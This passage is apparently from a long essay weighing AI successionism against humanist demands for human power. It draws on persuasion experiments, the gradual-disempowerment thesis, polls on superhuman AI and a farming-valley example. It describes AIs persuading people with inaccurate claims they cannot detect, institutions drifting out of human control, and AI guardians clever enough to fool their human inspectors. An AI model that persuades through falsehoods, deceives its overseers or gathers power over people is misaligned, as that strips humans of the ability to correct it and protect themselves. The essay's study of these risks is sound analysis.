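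The first generation to choose AI heirs could make it harder for the next to have children. Shiller wants land and energy to go to artificial creatures. Once AIs had inherited many farms, they might outbid young families for the remaining ones. Even if prices didn't rise, a woman who wanted a child might find no midwife or school nearby because most of her neighbours had chosen AI heirs, although none of them meant to penalise her.

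Singapore's experience suggests that money alone will not reverse a fall in births, so a low birth rate does not prove that parents face a penalty. A better test is whether people who want children can have them. If they can, and most still choose an AI, the cost of a child is a poor explanation for their choice.

### How well AI persuades

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides experimental evidence on whether an AI could talk the couple into their decision. In four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, 6,923 people held 18,978 typed conversations. The researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was a person or an AI. In the first three experiments, the partner argued for one of ten positions on British policy, typically for about 14 minutes. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before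 and afterwards. A control group talked with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

In the first two experiments, the AIs shifted opinion by 13.9 points more than the control conversations did. They beat elite competitive debaters by 6 points, although the debaters had practised and could win £1,000 bonuses. Debaters who then trained against the AI still lost by about 4 points. In the third experiment, professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations, lost by 5.9 points.

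The fourth experiment tested behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, those who had talked to an AI gave 21 pence more on average, and those who had talked to a canvasser gave just under 7 pence more.

The AIs seem to have won by supplying more information. They wrote nearly 300 words per message almost instantly, while a debater wrote about 54 words and took a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AIs to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the number of checkable claims in a conversation fell from about 37 to about 12, and the AIs did no better than the coached debaters. Inaccurate claims were about as closely linked to persuasion as accurate ones, and participants mostly could not tell them apart.

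These results show that people would have trouble noticing if an AI persuaded them with falsehoods. They do not show that the AIs manipulated anyone, because a person who changes her mind after hearing good reasons has not been manipulated.

Most of the effect also wore off. Hackenburg and colleagues questioned participants again in September 2026. Among those who had discussed policy, typically ten months earlier, the AIs' effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the charity conversations, neither the AIs nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

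None of these participants was deciding whether to have a child, and a wish for a family is presumably harder to shift than an opinion about policy. But the farming couple talk to their AI every day, and Hackenburg and colleagues leave to future research whether repeated conversations sustain or strengthen the effect.

Their results suggest two precautions. A law could require AIs to keep their messages short and slow when discussing whether to have children. It could also require a wait of several months before any irreversible step, such as sterilisation, provided that the AI heir did not discuss the subject during the wait. Humans can manipulate too, so a fair rule would also cover a grandmother or priest who lied to the couple to get them to have a baby.

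### Whether a chosen ending is a loss

If the couple and everyone like them choose freely by all these standards, a successionist can say they consented to the outcome, and it would satisfy Sutton's wish that change be voluntary. An experiential successionist would add that nothing of value has been lost, as long as the heirs have good experiences. One participant in the same online discussion felt no more attached to humans 10,000 years from now than to the AIs of that time, and expected neither group to resemble today's people more than the other in the ways that matter.

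If humanity ended because people chose AI heirs instead of children, some humanists would call it a loss even though nobody had wronged anyone. Danaher reports a thought experiment by the philosopher Samuel Scheffler that supports them. Everyone becomes infertile, so the people now alive are the last, but nobody dies early. Scheffler still expects widespread despair, because much of what people do would lose its point if nobody came after them.

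Danaher agrees about the despair but thinks artificial offspring could relieve it. He argues that people would miss having successors who share their values and continue their projects, and that such successors need not be biologically human. That seems right about some projects, such as a symphony, which an AI might enjoy as much as any human listener. But a researcher who has spent her life on a cure for cancer would get little comfort from heirs who cannot fall ill. The people in Scheffler's scenario also did not choose to be the last generation, and a generation that had chosen this might feel no despair. The humanist can answer that a loss may still be a loss even if people no longer mind it.

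The essay against successionism adds that choosing something repeatedly does not prove it is better, since an addict keeps choosing the drug. This is a good objection if the couple's attachment resembles an addiction. But a humanist who treats every preference for an AI over a child as an addiction, even a well-informed and unhurried one, is no longer considering what the couple want.

Other humanists would accept the ending. Humanism values both survival and self-direction, and here they conflict. Humanists who care most about self-direction may regret what people chose but have to respect it. Those who care most about survival can argue against that choice and offer parents money, but they could not force anyone to have children without giving up the principle of non-coercion that protects the farmers.

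### Children who did not choose to continue

A girl born into the continuing minority ten generations from now might be one of 90 million humans in a world that mostly belongs to AIs. She would grow old and fall ill while her neighbours' artificial offspring did not, and she would never have agreed to any of this. Shiller suggests that it may be unfair to create beings who are worse off in order to make the world more diverse.

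Her parents could reply that they wanted a child, not diversity. If they had chosen an AI heir, she would not exist, so if her life is worth living, it is hard to see how they wronged her. Shiller's principle doesn't require a victim, so he could still say that they should have chosen the AI. But by his own account, they may have had the right to refuse. The AI heirs did not choose their lives either, and their makers decided much more about their characters than any parent can about a child's.

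As an adult who knows what life is like outside, she can reasonably ask to be free to upload her mind or choose an AI heir herself. If one in ten of each generation left and the rest had only enough children to replace themselves, the 82 million would shrink to about 29 million after ten generations. The women who stayed would need an average of 2.3 children to make up for those who left. If half of each generation left, they would need 4.2, and at replacement level only about 80,000 people would remain after ten generations. The community's elders would therefore have a strong reason to keep the young ignorant of the alternatives. A guarantee for humans who want to continue should not help the elders keep people who want to leave.

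People should also be able to join the minority. At one child per woman, the majority would still have about four billion children in the first generation, and some of them would want large families. If 1% joined the minority, they would add about 40 million people, increasing its size by half. A law that protected only the families who signed up at the start would exclude these children because of their parents' choice.

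If everyone in some later generation freely decided to leave, humanity would end without a breach of the guarantee, because there would be nobody left who wanted to continue.

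## Gradual disempowerment and the humanist demand for power

Families who want to continue could keep their land, income and children while artificial minds run the world. They might then have no way to object if the arrangement changed. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humans could reach this position without any AI rebelling or planning to seize power, and that the loss of influence would be effectively irreversible and could plausibly lead to human extinction.

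### Why institutions serve people now

Kulveit and colleagues think economies and governments serve people mostly because they need people, and less because people deliberately steer them by voting, going on strike or boycotting companies. People tend to overlook this because they have never seen an economy or a state that could do without humans.

About 60% of national output in the United States has gone to workers for over a century, and consumer spending equals about 70% of output. A woman can buy coffee on her way to work because growers, drivers and baristas earn money by supplying it, and because her job pays her enough to buy it. If AIs take over the growing, the driving and her job, coffee may become cheaper to make, but nobody will have a reason to sell it to her unless she has money from somewhere else.

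Culture depends on people too, since recipes, religions and political ideas have always needed humans to repeat them. Harmful ideas have often spread, but those that ruined their believers tended to disappear when the believers' communities failed. Once AIs write, recommend and read most of what circulates, an idea could keep spreading even if it destroyed every human who adopted it.

Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Even a dictator has to worry that his troops will refuse to fire on a crowd. States that live on oil revenue need their citizens less and can ignore them more easily. AIs could give any government a similar source of income, along with police that never refuse an order. Norway's experience suggests that such income doesn't have to destroy a democracy, but Norway was a democracy before it found oil, and it still needs Norwegians to teach its children and staff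 its army.

### A series of lawful choices

Suppose the farming valley has a cooperative, a newspaper, a council and a police constable. A rival cooperative appoints an AI manager and undersells the valley's, so the valley's appoints one too. Readers come to prefer an AI's version of the newspaper, which covers whatever each of them cares about. The council asks an AI to draft its bylaws, and later to interpret them, because they have become too long for people to follow. When the constable retires, the inhabitants vote to replace him with machines, and crime falls. Young people stop training as bookkeepers because they expect the job to disappear, and soon nobody in the valley can check the accounts without an AI's help.

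Nobody broke a law or forced anyone to do anything, and most of these decisions made life better. But the inhabitants never voted on whether humans should stop running the valley.

People may notice little at first. Kulveit and colleagues use "relative disempowerment" for a world in which people stay rich but control a shrinking part of it. They compare it to the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America, which remain marginal in the countries around them even though their artists have better tools and larger audiences than ever. In "absolute disempowerment", people can no longer secure basic necessities. Entertainment might be almost free while food and housing are out of reach, as in the valley when the machines bid for farmland. Since relative disempowerment can look like prosperity, Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking measures such as AIs' share of national output and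 the fraction of major corporate decisions AIs make.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions can drift away from human interests even while each AI does exactly what its owner asks. If every farmer had a loyal AI adviser, the advisers might warn the cooperative's members that humans in general would be better off keeping human managers, but that their cooperative would go bankrupt if it did so alone. The members would need an agreement with all their competitors. Loyal advisers could make such agreements much easier to reach, since they could negotiate with little effort and check for cheating, and this seems the best hope of avoiding the problem. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody yet has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

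The process could also stop by itself. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, notes that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stalled while machines still needed people for some essential tasks, people would keep some of their bargaining power.

### How one loss speeds up others

People who lost their economic power might hope to use the state to get it back. Kulveit and colleagues warn that this would not solve the problem, because people would then depend on a state that no longer depended on them.

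The valley's finances illustrate the problem. Suppose the council taxes land rents at 10% and wages at 20%. After the machines make their offer, the council pays the subsidy of $36,000 a hectare to keep the inhabitants' 800 hectares of food land at the old price.

| Per year | Before the offer | After the offer |
|---|---|---|
| Tax on land rents | $3.2 million | $28.8 million |
| Tax on wages | $3.2 million | $3.2 million |
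| Subsidy for food land | none | $28.8 million |
| Left for everything else | $6.4 million | $3.2 million |

Before the offer, the inhabitants' work supplied half of the council's revenue. Afterwards it supplies a tenth, and most of the revenue goes back to the inhabitants as a subsidy. If the inhabitants all left, the machines could lease the last 800 hectares, and the tax on that rent would exactly replace the lost tax on wages. The council would be $28.8 million a year better off. It will keep paying the subsidy as long as the inhabitants elect it, but only their votes protect them from the council's financial interest in their leaving.

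Whoever paid the tax would have a reason to campaign against it and plenty of money to do so. Kulveit and colleagues point to the tobacco industry, which spent decades using its profits to influence laws and public attitudes. If AIs wrote most of the news, the inhabitants might also find it hard to learn what the council was planning.

Some people who build AI expect this kind of dependence. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) describes an interview with Tao Lin, who works on safeguards at Anthropic. Lin predicted that nearly everyone on Earth would become permanently unemployable and reliant on government welfare, and agreed that people should be angry with him and everyone else developing AI.

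People might also stop wanting to resist. In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Jan Kulveit argues that successionist ideas spread partly because they relieve discomfort. Engineers who know the dangers of AI and build it anyway want to think of themselves as good people. Others are sad that they may become obsolete, or want to be on the winning side of history. All of them can take comfort in believing that replacement is noble or inevitable, whether or not it is true. AIs may pass on softer versions of this belief, such as talk of a partnership between humans and machines.

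A reader objected that Kulveit was psychologising his opponents before answering their arguments, and that someone could write a very similar essay about people who fear AI. Kulveit replied that he had some of the same concerns about belief in AI doom. The objection is fair, because a comforting belief may still be true. But if people agree to give up power mainly because the alternative is painful to think about, their agreement is weaker evidence that giving it up is good for them.

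### Barnett's aristocrats

Matthew Barnett accepts that humanity's relative influence may eventually fall to a very low level, but he denies that this must hurt anyone. He cites the history of the landed aristocracy. Before the Industrial Revolution, a small landowning class held most of the wealth and controlled politics. Within one or two centuries, it played at most a minor role. Yet many aristocrats invested in the new industries and profited well, and others changed little and still lived well. Most of the new wealth had not come at their expense.

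Humans can become richer even as their share of output shrinks. If total output grows a thousandfold while humanity's share falls from 100% to 1%, humans are ten times as rich as before.

It works less well for things in fixed supply. As with Shulman and Bostrom's reserved share, humans could be rich in manufactured goods and still unable to rent the land they live on. Influence over the law is scarce in the same way, because one group can gain it only if others lose some. People who had lost the valley might therefore also have lost any power to get it back.

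The aristocrats also had three advantages that humans might not have. The first was that they owned valuable assets when the change began. Humanity as a whole would resemble them if it kept all its present property, but a tenant today who owns no land is more like a servant on the estate than its owner. Servants could look for work in the new factories, but the tenant would have no such option in an economy where machines did every job.

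Aristocrats also kept political power for a long time after their economic decline began. In Britain, the House of Lords could veto most legislation until 1911, so peers had decades to protect their interests while industrialists overtook them. Humans would have no such period if AIs took over the government as quickly as they took over the economy.

The third advantage was that aristocrats could join the new economy themselves. A duke's son had the same kind of mind as a banker's son and could learn the same trade. Barnett suggests humans could upload or upgrade their minds, but a person who has to do this to keep up is no longer continuing as she is. She could instead buy shares in AI companies, which would make her rich if she had savings to invest, but property would then be her only protection.

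The choice of aristocrats also matters. The British example shows that a class can lose its dominance while its members prosper. But Barnett acknowledges that violence against aristocrats occasionally erupted. Russian nobles lost their estates after the revolution of 1917, although many had shared in the country's industrial growth. Humans would most need a guarantee if their own decline resembled that of the Russian nobles.

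### What humanists want besides survival

The online essay against successionism argues that people and their descendants should be able to go on living and "wielding power", even if somebody proves that another arrangement would be better. It recommends a certain territoriality, in which people take ownership of their part of the universe and defend it. It also argues that democracy and liberalism get their legitimacy from people's attempts to govern themselves, and that a perfectly run bureaucracy of machines would not be a substitute.

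One of his thought experiments suggests a reason for wanting power that does not depend on pride. A woman walking in a forest meets a man who offers to replace the forest with something even more like a forest. When he asks what she likes about it, she mentions the smell, the variety and the rustling of leaves. He promises plastic plants with more of each. She still doesn't want them, although she can't list everything that would be missing.

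A commenter answered that a better forest is easy to imagine, with trees the size of redwoods, walkways between them, peaches growing on the branches and no mosquitoes. He is right that change can be an improvement. But the walker needs to be able to refuse the plastic version and accept the better one. The minimum guarantee is also a list, and it probably leaves out something that people will miss. If humans kept no power, they could not add it later.

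Other humanists defend loyalty to humans more directly. Nina Panickssery, an AI researcher whom the essay's author praises, defends preferring one's own kind. People can defend this preference without showing that humans are wiser or happier than their possible successors. Similarly, a father who saves for his daughter's education need not believe she deserves it more than every other child, and few people would tell him to give the money to a cleverer child instead.

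Successionists may reply that racists defend their preferences in the same way. The comparison has some force, since "my own kind" has often been an excuse for cruelty. But it matters what the preference is used to justify. A father may spend his savings on his daughter, but he may not rob other children for her. Similarly, preferring humans could justify keeping the valley for them, but it is a much weaker justification for owning conscious AIs or refusing them any place of their own.

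Another reason Jan Kulveit wants humans to keep power is that he thinks individual people could become much smarter and wiser, and that humanity as a group is even further from its limits. If so, a wiser humanity would make a better decision later about whether to hand over the world. He also argues that we do not understand consciousness or value well enough to know what replacing humans would destroy, and that people alive today have no right to decide on extinction for everyone who might come after them.

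These demands have begun to appear in public declarations. In October 2025 many public figures called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and controllably. The Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* quotes several of them. Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, asked for "human-centred AI that serves dignity and justice". Johnnie Moore, an American evangelical leader, wanted tools that cure diseases but no autonomous machines smarter than humans. In 2026, Sigal Samuel called in Vox for a new humanism to oppose the successionists.

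The condition about public support partly answers the complaint that nobody has asked most of humanity for its consent. But it would apply before anyone built superintelligence, and would not by itself give the public a say afterwards. A population could approve a system that scientists considered controllable and then lose control of its institutions through lawful choices like the valley's.

### Whether a human veto is domination

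The commenter who imagined a better forest also replied to the essay's appeal to territoriality. If humans may pursue their own goals without justifying them to anyone, AIs may do the same and might claim the whole reachable universe, and the companies that build AI could ignore every argument against building it. The essay's author could answer that everyone is entitled only to a fair part of the universe, but then someone has to decide the size of each part, and appealing to one's own goals does not settle that.

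Successionists can also object that a permanent human veto would be a form of domination. The political philosopher Philip Pettit holds that a person is unfree if someone else can interfere in her life at will, even if they never do, so a slave with a kind master is still unfree. Conscious AIs that had to ask humans for permission before every important decision would be unfree in the same way, however considerate the humans were.

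Barnett already makes much of this argument when he says that protecting AIs from abuse, as the law protects children, is not enough.

But a humanist can say the same about humans. If safety and good treatment are not enough for AIs, it is hard to see why they should be enough for the people in the valley, who are also adults. Barnett could reply that humans would keep the same legal autonomy as everyone else and lose only their relative influence. That is consistent as long as the autonomy is secure, but humans whose rights depended on the goodwill of much stronger beings would be in the position Pettit worried about.

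Some versions of human control are difficult to defend. If digital minds outnumbered humans a million to one, a human veto over every law would give humans the kind of power British peers had before 1911, probably with less justification. A different commenter asked what would happen if keeping humans in control caused enormous suffering among AIs, or if human governments tended towards totalitarianism. A human veto would not prevent either, and the humans who held it might be a small and unpleasant group.

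A narrower veto is easier to justify. Under the United States Constitution, no state can lose its equal vote in the Senate without its consent. Wyoming can therefore keep its two senators even if the other 49 states object, but it can't write California's laws. Humans could have a similar right to block any change to their guarantee, while AIs decided everything else.

The boundary would not always be clear. A factory a thousand kilometres away might warm the valley until its crops failed, and the farmers would say this affected their guarantee. If the veto covered every such effect, it would again cover most of what the machines did on Earth, but if it didn't, the machines could ruin the valley without changing the law. A court would have to decide which effects counted, and both sides would care a great deal about who its judges were.

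### Polls about replacement and control

Max Tegmark, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, described twelve possible futures in his 2017 book *Life 3.0*. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises them. Six are especially useful here because they differ in who holds power as well as in what happens to humans. The last column applies the minimum guarantee to each.

| Scenario | What happens to humans | Who holds power | Could it meet the guarantee? |
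|---|---|---|---|
| Libertarian utopia | They live peacefully beside AIs, thanks to property rights | Owners, human and artificial | Only for people who own enough |
| Egalitarian utopia | They live beside cyborgs and uploads, without property, on a guaranteed income | Unspecified | Yes |
| Benevolent dictator | They live under strict rules, which most of them approve of | An AI | Yes |
| Enslaved god | They may do well or badly from an AI's inventions | The humans who control the AI | Depends on those humans |
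| Zookeeper | Some survive but feel like zoo animals | An AI | Not for everyone |
| Descendants | AIs replace them, and they regard the AIs as worthy heirs | AIs | Only if nobody wants to continue |

A benevolent dictator could respect all three clauses for centuries, so anyone who still objects to its rule must want something besides the minimum.

*Superintelligence survey* (Tegmark, 2017) asked visitors to the institute's website which scenario they preferred, whether they wanted superintelligence at all, and who should be in control if it arrived. These are almost the right questions, since they separate survival from power. But the first 14,866 respondents had chosen to take part, and many had presumably come to the site because they were interested in AI, so even a sample of that size is weak evidence of what the general public wants.

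Later polls used better samples but less suitable questions. For *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the polling firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. Respondents read that "superhuman AI" meant systems that far exceed the best humans at virtually all mental tasks, and that its supporters promised enormous benefits while its critics warned of extreme risks. They then rated possible reasons for and against developing it.

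In a survey of Americans, 65% said the prospect of AI replacing human decision-making was a good reason not to develop it. The figure was 66% for both human extinction and AI becoming impossible to control. Taken at face value, these results show that Americans mind losing their say in decisions about as much as they mind human extinction.

That reading is probably too strong. All six risks scored between 61 and 66%, so respondents may have been expressing a general dislike of superhuman AI without comparing the risks. The wording may also have confused some of them. They had to say whether each risk was a good or bad reason *not* to develop the technology, and 23% called human extinction a bad reason. Some of these people may not have minded extinction, or may have thought it too unlikely to matter, but others probably meant that extinction would be bad.

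Among respondents who knew most about what current AI can do, 75% objected to the replacement of human decision-making and 79% to extinction, compared with 49% and 48% among those who knew least. Still, 67% of respondents considered the prospect of solving all major scientific challenges a good reason to develop superhuman AI, and 53% said the same of expanding human capabilities and consciousness.

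The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) adds that 64% wanted superhuman AI either delayed until it was proven safe and controllable or never developed, while only 5% wanted it developed as quickly as possible. The institute campaigns for a ban, which is a reason for some caution about its interpretation. The question also combined safety with control, so people who would happily live under a safe AI that nobody controlled had no obvious way to say so.

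Polls from 2026 point in the same direction, with some qualifications:

- Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of Americans were concerned about a potential threat to human survival, and that 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies.
- CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults in September 2026. Most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but very few wanted to stop AI completely. They preferred to slow it down, partly because they thought the United States had to compete with China.
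- According to Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, 46% of Americans in August 2026 had confidence in AI to act in the public interest. Yet fewer than one in ten would let it make final decisions without supervision on matters such as hiring, loans and parole.
- Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, reports that over half of American voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI.

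The Rutgers survey comes closest to testing coexistence without control. Many people who expect AI to serve the public still want a human to make the final decision. But parole decisions today are very different from a future in which an AI had governed well for fifty years, and people might get used to being governed that way. Teslo discusses a poll closer to that future, in which Blue Rose Research asked slightly more than 2,000 Americans about Silicon Valley's visions of an AI utopia. The respondents did not find these visions desirable.

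Attitudes towards AIs themselves could change too. For *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), about fifty experts estimated how citizens would feel once digital minds existed. Their median estimates were that half would favour basic protection from harm for digital minds, and that 30% would favour civil rights as well. If these forecasts are right, most people would at most support protecting digital minds from harm, and would not want to share political power with them.

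A successionist need not accept any of this as decisive. Established groups have often opposed sharing power with newcomers, and majorities have been wrong about it before. Nearly all of the representative polling described here also comes from the United States, so it does not show what farmers in India or Brazil would accept. The polls do show that a handover now would lack the consent of most Americans, which is a serious problem for anyone who, like Richard Sutton, wants change to be voluntary.

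### Rights that their holders cannot enforce

Some people benefit from rights they cannot enforce. A two-year-old can't sue anyone, but in most countries the law protects her reasonably well. Adults enforce her rights because they love their own children and remember being small. AIs would never have been human and might have no human relatives, so humans would need some other reason to expect the same care from them.

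The minimum guarantee also has to last much longer than a childhood. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that whoever runs the government will suspend it, and humans cannot restore it. The guarantee then has about a 37% chance of surviving a century and a 5% chance of surviving three centuries, or roughly ten generations. For a 90% chance of surviving three centuries, the annual risk would have to be below one in 2,800.

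Suppose instead that humans have enough power to restore the guarantee, with a one in five chance each year of ending a suspension. The guarantee would then be in force about 95% of the time, even with the same 1% annual risk of losing it. Being able to correct a failure helps the valley more than any realistic improvement in the original promise would. This applies only to losses that people can reverse. Restoring the ban on killing after five years would not bring back anyone killed in the meantime, so humans would also need enough power to prevent some breaches in the first place.

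Someone also has to interpret the guarantee. A council that wanted to save its $28.8 million could leave the law unchanged but decide that a flat in the city was an acceptable place to continue, or that a farmer who had stopped complaining no longer wanted to stay. Kulveit and colleagues warn that AIs might write laws too complex for humans to understand without an AI's help. Under such laws, a farmer might never learn that he had a strong case.

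The demand for power therefore seems to follow, at least in part, from the guarantee itself. Anyone who sincerely promises the farmers that their great-grandchildren may stay has a reason to give them some means of holding later governments to that promise. Utilitarians and believers in rights could both accept this reason, because it does not depend on humans being superior to AIs or entitled to rule them.

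A successionist can answer that humans need not hold the power themselves. Shulman and Bostrom hope for digital minds that would want to protect people, and such minds might defend the valley far better than its inhabitants could. If these guardians were completely reliable, the farmers would need no power of their own. But nobody knows how to make an AI whose goals will stay the same for three centuries, or how to check whether they have changed. The farmers would therefore want to be able to inspect their guardians and replace any that failed, which is itself a considerable power.

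It may also be more than they could keep. Human inspections would mean little if the guardians were clever enough to fool the inspectors. No human institution has protected its weakest members without interruption for three hundred years, and a successionist could fairly say that humanists are asking for more certainty than they have ever had from one another. But humans have often recovered from bad governments, partly because those governments needed their taxes and obedience.

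The guarantee still requires less power than many humanists want humans to have. The valley's inhabitants would need courts whose reasoning they could follow, news that did not come only from the machines, enough control over their food and energy that nobody could starve them into agreement, and a veto over changes to their guarantee. They would not need to govern other minds or decide what happened in distant solar systems. Humanists who want humanity to steer the whole future have to argue for that separately.

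It is also more than Barnett clearly offers. If the decline he accepts left humans unable to block a repeal of their rights, they would keep those rights only as long as the AIs chose to respect them.
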